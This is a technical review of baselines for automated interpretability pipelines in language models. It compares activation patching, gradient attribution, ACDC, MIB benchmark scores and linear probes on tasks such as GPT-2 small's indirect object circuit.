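# Baselines for Automated Interpretability Pipelines: What Simpler Methods Achieve at Localization and Explanation

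## What an automated interpretability pipeline does and what a baseline tests

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it is slow manual work in which a researcher picks out a part of the network, runs experiments on it and writes down what the part seems to do. An automated interpretability pipeline does this with little or no human labor, usually by having a language model write the descriptions. Automation is appealing because a large model can hold millions of features to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the approach to the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck.

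Such pipelines have many components, and a good score does not show that all of them were necessary. A baseline is a simpler method that is run on the same task and scored the same way. If the pipeline does not beat it, the extra components add nothing on that task.

### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which process a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mainly move information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. A component is any part of the model that researchers can study separately, down to a single neuron in an MLP layer.

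An activation is the set of numbers a component produces while the network processes an input. Activations change with every prompt, while the network's weights are fixed after training. Nearly all interpretability methods read or overwrite activations.

Attention heads and MLP layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers representing the token, and each attention head and MLP layer adds its output. Ignoring some rescaling, the stream after two layers is h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂, where h₀ is the embedding, aᵢ is the summed output of layer i's attention heads and mᵢ is the output of its MLP layer. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's output with its output from a different prompt and see how the prediction changes.

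Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units of study. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in activation space, meaning particular combinations of many neurons' values. Barez and colleagues use the term only for something that both predicts a concept and influences the behavior tied to that concept. In everyday usage, it covers any direction that a method returns as a unit.

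Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular way to find features without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. The standard training objective penalizes reconstruction error plus the total size of the z's, which keeps almost all of the z's at zero. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used dictionaries with 64 entries for every number in the activation and allowed 32 entries to be active at a time. The entries have no names, so a person or a program still has to describe what each one responds to.

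Another common tool, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

### From a behavior to a tested explanation

In the indirect object task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out largely by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and their account has become a standard test case for automated systems.

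The first step is to turn a hunch that the model can do something into a set of prompts and a measure of success. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To supply replacement activations, they also made a matching set of prompts with three unrelated names, where no single answer is right.

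Localization takes the prompts, the measure and a list of candidate components, and returns the components responsible for the behavior. The usual tool is activation patching, which runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces one head's output with its output on a three-name prompt, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Using a refined version of this method and working backward from the output, Wang and colleagues found three late heads that directly promote the right name, then four earlier heads that influence those three, and eventually a circuit of 26 heads.

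A list of heads explains very little, so the next stage is observation. The pipeline takes one component and some prompts, and measures the tokens the head attends to, the logit lens reading of its output, and the effect of patching it on different sentences. On average, the three late heads put more than half of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's score.

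Then somebody has to explain the measurements in words. Wang and colleagues proposed that the three heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. The four heads before them keep them from attending to the repeated name, and still earlier heads detect the repetition. The whole circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

Testing checks this explanation against evidence that was not used to produce it. If name movers copy, they should copy names in general. Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights that determine what each head writes. For name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The 95% figure would be hard to interpret without that comparison. In an automated pipeline, a second language model often runs the test. It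 may grade the explanation against an expert's, or use it to predict activations on new text, as in the widely used procedure for SAE features that Barez and colleagues describe.

Many published systems automate only one of these stages. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for the circuit and left its interpretation to people. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to do the same search and also left the interpretation to people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, started with a circuit that earlier researchers had found, and their agent only explained its parts. A high score on that task is therefore not evidence that the agent could have found the heads.

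Some systems perform more of the pipeline. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates two others, one that extracts SAE features and one that explains them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) combines circuit finding with written interpretations of the signals that attention heads respond to. A language model then judges each interpretation on 20 strong examples mixed with 20 random ones.

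### What a baseline tests

Heap and colleagues give an example of a score that looks good until it is compared with a baseline. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text had activated the feature. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

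Scores dropped to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the test was not simply broken. The explanations for the random networks may still have been correct. Features in those networks tended to respond to one or a handful of tokens, and a description like "responds to this word" is easy to write and confirm. But a high score could not establish that the features reflected anything the model had learned. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, repeated the comparison on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained model did slightly better on explanation scores and clearly better on most measures that use labeled concepts.

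A network with random weights is a null control. Other comparisons test different things, and the table shows how each one applies to the indirect object task.

| Comparison | Question | On the indirect object task |
|---|---|---|
| Null control | Is there any signal? | A random set of heads, as large as the proposed circuit |
| Simple method alone | Is the machinery needed? | A ranking of heads by the drop in logit difference when each is patched |
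| One-pass system | Is autonomy needed? | A language model that gets one fixed batch of measurements on a head and describes it once |
| Black-box baseline | Is access to the internals needed? | An investigator that sees only prompts and GPT-2 small's answers |
| Ceiling | How much room is left? | The head descriptions that Wang and colleagues published |

Null controls take little effort, but the kind of randomness matters. Any large enough piece of a network may preserve some of the behavior, so Khadka compares each circuit with a random one that has the same number of connections. For groupings of heads, Haklay and colleagues shuffle the heads into random groups of the same sizes. For explanations meant to help people, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how well people predict the model's behavior without an explanation.

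A simple method is a harder baseline to beat, since it picks up real signal too. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), one baseline for these descriptions was a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a working rule it calls "method minimalism", in which researchers start with methods such as prompting or probing (training a small classifier on activations) and add complexity only after those have failed.

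Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their own circuit. Their naive version left out the heads that lower the model's score for the right answer and the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing. It matched the whole model's performance about as closely as the full circuit did. The full circuit did better only when the researchers knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads, and a more intensive search for failures found large ones in both circuits.

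The one-pass system is useful because it differs so little from the agent. In the experiments by Haklay and colleagues, both run on Claude Opus 4.1 and use the same tools, but the agent picks its own experiments, while the one-pass system gets the results of a fixed set. A difference in score then comes from the freedom to choose experiments. If the one-pass system used a weaker model, that could also explain the difference.

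In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they repeated the other name as well, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The researchers conceded that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. A black-box baseline measures what can be found without studying the internals. Researchers give an investigator only the model's inputs and outputs and count what it finds. If the same investigator does better with a tool for reading the internals, the gain is that tool's uplift.

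A ceiling can come from the set-up. Khadka's agent works with only the 3,000 highest-ranked of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, so no circuit it returns should preserve the behavior better than all 3,000 together. The usual ceiling for written explanations is an expert's answer, which is less reliable. Haklay and colleagues rechecked a head in a Pythia model that earlier researchers had labeled a "previous token" head, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that disagreed with the published label would lose points even though it might be right.

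### Localization and explanation are different tasks

In a localization task, the answer is a set of components or directions, and it is scored by intervening on the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents a benchmark with one track for circuits and one for causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model computes on the way to an answer. Neither track gives credit for a written description. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the circuit track is scored by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behavior, and the causal-variable track by whether changing the variable at the proposed location changes the output as expected.

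In an explanation task the answer is text, and some of these tasks involve no localization. FIND, a benchmark presented in MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, tests agents on functions with known descriptions, such as an artificial neuron that responds to words for ground transportation. The agent tries inputs and writes down what the function does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers. The agent starts with the correct circuit and has to name each component's role.

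An algorithm can localize a behavior well without explaining it. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections for the task of completing year ranges ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the resulting list does not include what any of the connections carries.

A model may also have many faithful circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections specific to one frequency range also worked for the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed, so explaining each circuit as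 a separate mechanism would have meant describing accidental results of the search.

A model can give a good explanation without localizing anything. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments.

The two kinds of score can conflict for the same heads. The description "copies the right name to the output" is well supported for the name movers in GPT-2 small. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. A method that ranked heads only by the damage from removing them could miss the heads whose job the researchers understood best.

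## Finding circuits with ablation, patching or gradient attribution alone

The simplest way to find the parts of a network behind a behavior is to remove them one at a time and see how the output changes. This doesn't require using a language model or reading activations. Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing each part, for all parts at once, with about as much compute as running the network a few times. A pipeline that localizes a behavior has to beat both methods, which is difficult on standard tests.

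### What replaces a removed component

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, which may be far from anything the component normally produces, so the damage may come from the strange value rather than from the missing information. Adding random noise has the same problem. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation is another name for activation patching with a matched prompt, such as the three-name sentences in the indirect object task.

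*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and counterfactual ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts. If the prompts share a sentence template and differ only in names, ablation preserves the grammar and changes only the information about the names. Researchers usually want this, but it means that the replacement prompts partly define the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, if the counterfactual prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

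Researchers also have to choose what to patch. Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component, while patching an edge changes only one component's contribution to the input of one later component. Miller and colleagues list six such choices, including which token positions to patch and whether to remove the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

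No single replacement value for ablated activations works best on every task. Conmy and colleagues measured how well their search algorithm, ACDC, recovered circuits that people had already worked out, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is roughly the chance that a true edge outranks a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the indirect object task, ACDC scored 0.869 with counterfactual activations and 0.539 with zeros. On a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reverses lists, it scored 0.200 with counterfactual activations and 1.000 with zeros.

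The quantity that all these experiments measure is the indirect effect. For a component c with activation a(x) on the normal prompt x and a(x′) on the counterfactual prompt x′, it is

IE(c) = m(x, with c's activation set to a(x′)) − m(x),

where m is the measure of success, such as the logit difference. A large negative value means that the component was helping. Researchers average the effect over many prompt pairs. Each component needs its own forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which is manageable, but about 32,000 edges, which is slow even for a model that small.

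### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Write δ = a(x′) − a(x) for the change in the activation. For small changes, any smooth function is close to a straight line, and a Taylor expansion makes this precise:

m(a + δ) = m(a) + ∇m·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇m is the gradient, the slope of m with respect to each number in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Dropping everything after the slope term gives

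IE(c) ≈ δ·∇m.

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute. It estimates the effect of patching an edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output between the two prompts by the gradient at v's input. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass computes the gradient at every point in the network, so three passes are enough to estimate the effects of all 32,000 edges.

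The approximation is inaccurate when the curve is not close to straight. Suppose the success measure depends on one unit through m = tanh(a), which is steep near zero and flattens as it approaches 1. On the normal prompt a = 3, and on the counterfactual prompt a = 0. Patching lowers m from 0.995 to 0, so the true effect is −0.995. But the unit is saturated at a = 3, where the slope is only about 0.01, so the estimate is −3 × 0.01 = −0.03. A ranking by attribution would put this unit near the bottom. Patching in the other direction, from the counterfactual prompt toward the normal one, makes the estimate too large. The slope at zero is 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times the true effect.

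Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope over several points between the two activations:

IE(c) ≈ δ · (average of ∇m at Z points between a and a + δ).

With five evenly spaced points, the slopes in the example run from 0.02 to 0.92 and average 0.33, which gives −0.995. One way to apply the idea to a whole network is to interpolate each layer's activations separately, which takes about Z passes per layer. Another is to interpolate only the input embeddings and let the network compute everything else, which takes about Z passes in total.

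Another repair is to keep the next term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute it with one extra backward pass per component, without building the full matrix H. They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature. The two were almost uncorrelated, and correcting for local curvature alone was worse than making no correction.

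For the five most important heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object task, attribution patching's error averaged 18.1% of the range of the true effects. The second-order correction reduced this to 12.0%. Splitting the change into five small steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.0%, slightly better than integrated gradients with ten points (3.3%). A single correction can increase the error when the change is large. On the same task in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18%.

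Such errors can leave an important head out of a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps to detect the repeated name, and exact patching ranked it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect more than fourfold and ranked it 27th, so a circuit made of its top 26 heads would have left it out. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. Overall, though, 95% of the top 20 heads from attribution patching were also in the top 20 from exact patching.

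Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass instead of adding more passes. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The rules hold constant the attention weights, the scaling factor in normalization layers, and the part of each activation function that acts as a gate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as backpropagating through a replacement model that has the same outputs as the original but different gradients.

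In the tanh example, the rule rewrites tanh(a) as a times tanh(a)/a and freezes the second factor at 0.33. The estimate is then −3 × 0.33 ≈ −0.995, which is exact only because the replacement value is zero. If it were 1, the true effect would be −0.23, but RelP would estimate −0.66 and attribution patching −0.02.

| Method | Cost per pair of prompts | Estimate for the saturated unit |
|---|---|---|
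| Exact patching | One forward pass per component or edge | −0.995 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass in all | −0.030 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | About five passes, or five per layer | −0.995 |
| Second-order correction | Two backward passes per component | −0.118 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | Ten backward passes per component | −0.977 |
| RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass in all | −0.995 |

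Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 indirect object prompts in eight models. RelP's gains over attribution patching were largest in the residual stream and the MLP layers, and smaller for attention outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also found circuits of SAE features in a small Pythia model that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points. However, someone has to pick suitable rules for each architecture.

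### Two components that do the same job

Exact patching also has a weakness: it can miss redundant components when it patches them one at a time. Suppose two heads each write 1 when they detect the right name and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the success measure is m = min(1, a + b), where a and b are the heads' outputs. Patching either head alone leaves m at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so both indirect effects are zero, even though patching the two together reduces m to 0.

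Attribution patching fails here too, because the curve is flat at a + b = 2. Any method that changes one head while holding the other fixed also fails, however accurately it follows the curve. Interpolating the inputs works better, because both heads then fall from 1 to 0 together. The slope for each head is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second half, which averages to 0.5. Each head therefore gets −0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1. RelP's rule also gives −0.5 each, so both of these approximate methods are more useful than the exact one on this example.

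Real networks contain redundant components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with two interchangeable heads to test how search algorithms handle this redundancy. ACDC found only one head, because it could remove the first without hurting performance, which then made the second essential. A gradient-based ranking found neither head.

### ACDC against edge attribution

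ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues presented in 2023, automates the patching that researchers had spent weeks doing by hand to find a circuit. The algorithm works backward through the network from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with that edge's value on the counterfactual prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. By default, it measures the shift by KL divergence, which compares the model's full probabilities for the next token before and after the replacement.

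The researchers also adapted two older pruning methods as baselines. One learned a mask over the components by gradient descent. The other ranked components by a gradient-based importance score, which after the adaptation was attribution patching with the sign removed. ACDC recovered the published circuits best when it used KL divergence. With the logit difference, which is also a reasonable metric, the gradient ranking outperformed ACDC on two tasks. ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on the indirect object task, where the gradient ranking scored 0.836, and from 0.853 to 0.461 on the year-completion task, where the gradient ranking scored 0.706.

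However, a null control in the same paper counted against the gradient ranking and the learned mask. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small trained model so that it could no longer do a simple copying task, then tested whether each algorithm could find a circuit in it that reproduced the trained model's predictions. All the algorithms did far worse than on the trained model, as they should. But with zero ablation, the gradient ranking and the learned mask had some success on the shuffled model, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

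Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges rather than whole components. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge in three passes and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence had the higher AUC on the third. Edge attribution patching cannot use KL divergence because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient there is zero.

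This result was strange, since attribution patching only approximates the experiment that ACDC performs. Syed and colleagues checked whether the approximation was accurate enough to explain the result, and found that it was not. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching scores and made effects look about twice as large as they were. Because the ranking was still useful, a method's agreement with exact patching is a poor guide to how well it recovers circuits. RelP's high correlations are therefore also limited evidence that it recovers circuits well.

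The comparison's weak point was its ground truth, a set of circuits that people had found by hand. The circuit for the indirect object task had 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues warned that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Syed and colleagues also found that pruning with edge attribution first and then running ACDC on what remained worked better than edge attribution alone.

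### The circuit track of MIB

The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) needs no answer key of circuits found by hand, because it scores faithfulness to the model's own behavior:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m(N) is the logit difference of the full network, m(C) is the logit difference when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) is the logit difference when they replace everything. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the full network's performance, and 1 means it matches the full network. The score can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

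Since a larger circuit is nearly always more faithful, MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness (f) against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. A method scores well on CPR by finding the parts of the model that help with the task, and on CMD by matching the full model, including the parts that hurt.

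The baselines cover GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The baselines include only the 11 combinations of model and task in which the model does the task well.

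As a null control, Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score and averaged over three seeds. The resulting circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 and a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32. These values result from the benchmark's scoring, which interpolates linearly between its two largest circuit sizes, 50% and 100% of the edges. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

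The same arithmetic gives small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits were useless at every size below 10% of the edges and perfect from 10% up, its CMD would be about 0.07, a respectable score. But 10% of GPT-2 small's edges is some 3,200 connections, far more than anyone could explain one by one.

The benchmark also includes one network whose circuit is known. Following an earlier project called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer to solve the indirect object task using a circuit they had chosen in advance. They could then score the ranking of edges directly against that circuit, using AUC.

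| Method | GPT-2, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen, multiple choice (CMD) | InterpBench (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
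| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across the benchmark. The learned mask, which trains a separate weight for every edge, was no better in most settings and needed too much memory for the larger models. The extra passes of integrated gradients did not always improve results. On Llama, the largest model, plain edge attribution had an equal or better CMD in four of five settings, but it fell behind on CPR, scoring 0.85 on the indirect object task against 2.08 for integrated gradients.

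Scoring neurons instead of edges gave a poor CMD in every setting. MIB counts a neuron as a share of all its component's outgoing edges, so a circuit built from neurons reaches the size limit quickly. CPR results were mixed, but on multiple-choice questions, neuron scores from integrated gradients had the best CPR of any method on both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for edge scores from integrated gradients on the inputs.

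Exact edge patching gave odd results. It ought to do at least as well as attribution, which only estimates the effects that exact patching measures. It scored best on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but on Qwen's indirect object task it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for integrated gradients. On InterpBench, it ranked the true edges worse than random scores did, at 0.28 against 0.44.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each edge alone, and removing many edges together can have a quite different effect, as with the two redundant heads. They add that the learned mask, which considers many edges at once, was not the best method either.

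Too few examples should push an AUC toward 0.5, not below it. Redundancy could explain a score of 0.28. If the true edges can substitute for one another, each has a measured effect of zero, and irrelevant edges with small accidental effects rank above them. Nobody has shown that this happens on InterpBench.

In newer work, Zhang and Wang ran their five-step correction on MIB one edge at a time, so it estimates the same isolated effects that exact patching measures. On the indirect object task with Qwen, it scored a CMD of 0.018, as good as integrated gradients. If exact patching failed on Qwen because it measures each edge in isolation, the corrected estimates should have failed too. The more likely cause is the small number of examples or some detail of how exact patching was run.

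### Gains since the benchmark

Three teams entered the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which invited researchers to beat these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the most successful entries combined or refined the simple methods.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from plain attribution and both kinds of integrated gradients. They also used the scores from integrated gradients as the starting point for a learned mask. Their best version averaged all four sets of scores. Nikankin and colleagues also used integrated gradients but changed how they picked edges. They resampled the training prompts, discarded edges whose scores changed sign, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. They then assembled the circuit with an optimization program. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input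 to output instead of single edges.

The four-way average had the best CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, at 2.43 on MIB's private test set. On that set, exact patching scored 2.39 and integrated gradients scored 1.89, so the ensemble's lead over the best simple method was 0.04. The published table overstates the gain because it compares entries run on the private set with baseline scores that Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set, including 1.85 for integrated gradients. In Qwen, the same ensemble scored 1.88 on the private set, compared with 1.73 for integrated gradients.

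The new way of picking edges scored 1.89 on GPT-2 small, the same as the private baseline, and 2.39 on Llama, where the baseline scored 2.04. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 that integrated gradients scored without special selection. Path scoring, like exact patching, did much worse on Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57, than on GPT-2 small, with 0.02.

Zhang and Wang reported further gains in 2026, using the official scoring on the public test set. In five of the six settings they completed, the five-step correction beat both plain edge attribution and integrated gradients on CPR and CMD. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, its CPR was 2.24, compared with 1.83 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues had measured 2.30 for exact patching. The largest improvement was for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, where the CMD fell from 0.070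 to 0.027. For Gemma on the indirect object task, integrated gradients still had a much higher CPR, 3.29 compared with 2.15.

Differences of a few hundredths in CMD between papers mean little. When Zhang and Wang ran plain edge attribution on Qwen for the indirect object task, they got a CMD of 0.04, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 0.15 for the same method, model and task.

### When the search and the score use the same ablation

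MIB computes faithfulness with counterfactual ablation, and methods that search with counterfactual ablation do best on it. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with mean activations, using the same algorithm and prompts. Optimal ablation, which learns a fixed replacement value chosen to do as little damage as possible, scored 0.30. Mueller and colleagues had expected the counterfactual search to do better because it resembles the test more closely and isolates the distinction that the prompt pairs capture.

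The order reverses on InterpBench, where scoring compares the ranking with the true edges and involves no ablation. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. These results come from a single small network and the differences are modest, but they suggest that part of counterfactual search's advantage on MIB comes from matching the scoring method rather than from finding more of the right edges.

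A method designed to find faithful circuits can also be less accurate than a simpler method at scoring individual components. GIM, a gradient method that corrects for the way attention redistributes weight, is designed to improve edge-level faithfulness scores. Zhang and Wang checked its estimates for individual heads against exact patching and found them less accurate than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

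An automated pipeline can easily report a false gain this way. Suppose its agent and the evaluation both patch with counterfactual prompts, while the baseline is edge attribution with mean ablation. The pipeline could then show a CMD of 0.03 against the baseline's 0.29 even if its agent contributed nothing, because the baseline would also score 0.03 with the same prompts. The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same counterfactual pairs, number of examples and circuit sizes. Scoring both circuits again with an ablation that neither search used would show how much of any remaining lead depends on using the same ablation for search and evaluation.

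Gradient attribution is quite a strong baseline. On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, a pipeline needs a CMD below 0.03 to improve on it, and gradient attribution takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

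## Finding concepts in activations with probes and mean differences alone

Ablation and gradient attribution find the components behind a behavior. Pipelines are also used to find directions in activation space that represent a concept, such as whether a text mentions baseball or which continent a city is on. Probes and mean differences find these directions from labeled examples, and a hundred or so are often enough. These methods detect concepts at least as well as SAEs in most published comparisons.

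### Probes, mean differences and masks

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h and turns it into a probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labeled examples, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights w form a direction in activation space.

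The difference-in-means direction requires no training:

w = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it).

The score of a new activation h is w·h. Researchers can also use w to steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the activation as the model generates text, so h becomes h + αw.

A learned mask selects some of the activation's own numbers, called its raw dimensions, and swaps them between prompts. If h_b comes from a base prompt and h_c from a counterfactual prompt, the edited activation is

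h′ = h_b + m ⊙ (h_c − h_b),

where m contains a 1 for each dimension to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training looks for an m that makes the model answer as if only the concept had changed.

A two-dimensional example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose mentioning baseball adds 1 to the first number in the activation, while formal language adds 2 to both numbers.

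| Text | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, no baseball | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Formal, no baseball | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Informal, baseball | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, baseball | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The baseball texts average (2, 1) and the others (1, 1), so the difference in means is (1, 0). This direction ranks the formal text without baseball above the informal text with baseball, which is one error in four pairs and gives an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained on these texts converges on the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the effect of formality and separates the texts perfectly.

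The difference in means is better for steering. Adding it, (1, 0), to an activation has exactly the same effect as mentioning baseball. The probe's direction, (1, −1), includes a correction for formality that helps to classify texts. But adding it to an activation also makes the text less formal, and it raises the baseball signal (the first number minus the second) by 2 instead of 1.

No mask on the raw dimensions works here. Suppose the base is an informal text without baseball at (0, 0), and the counterfactual is a formal text with baseball at (3, 2). Swapping only the first number gives (3, 0), which has a baseball signal of 3, and no real text has that signal. Swapping only the second gives a baseball signal of −2. Swapping both gives the right signal, 1, but also makes the text formal.

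### Null controls for probes

A probe has parameters of its own, so it can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. Their main example was predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

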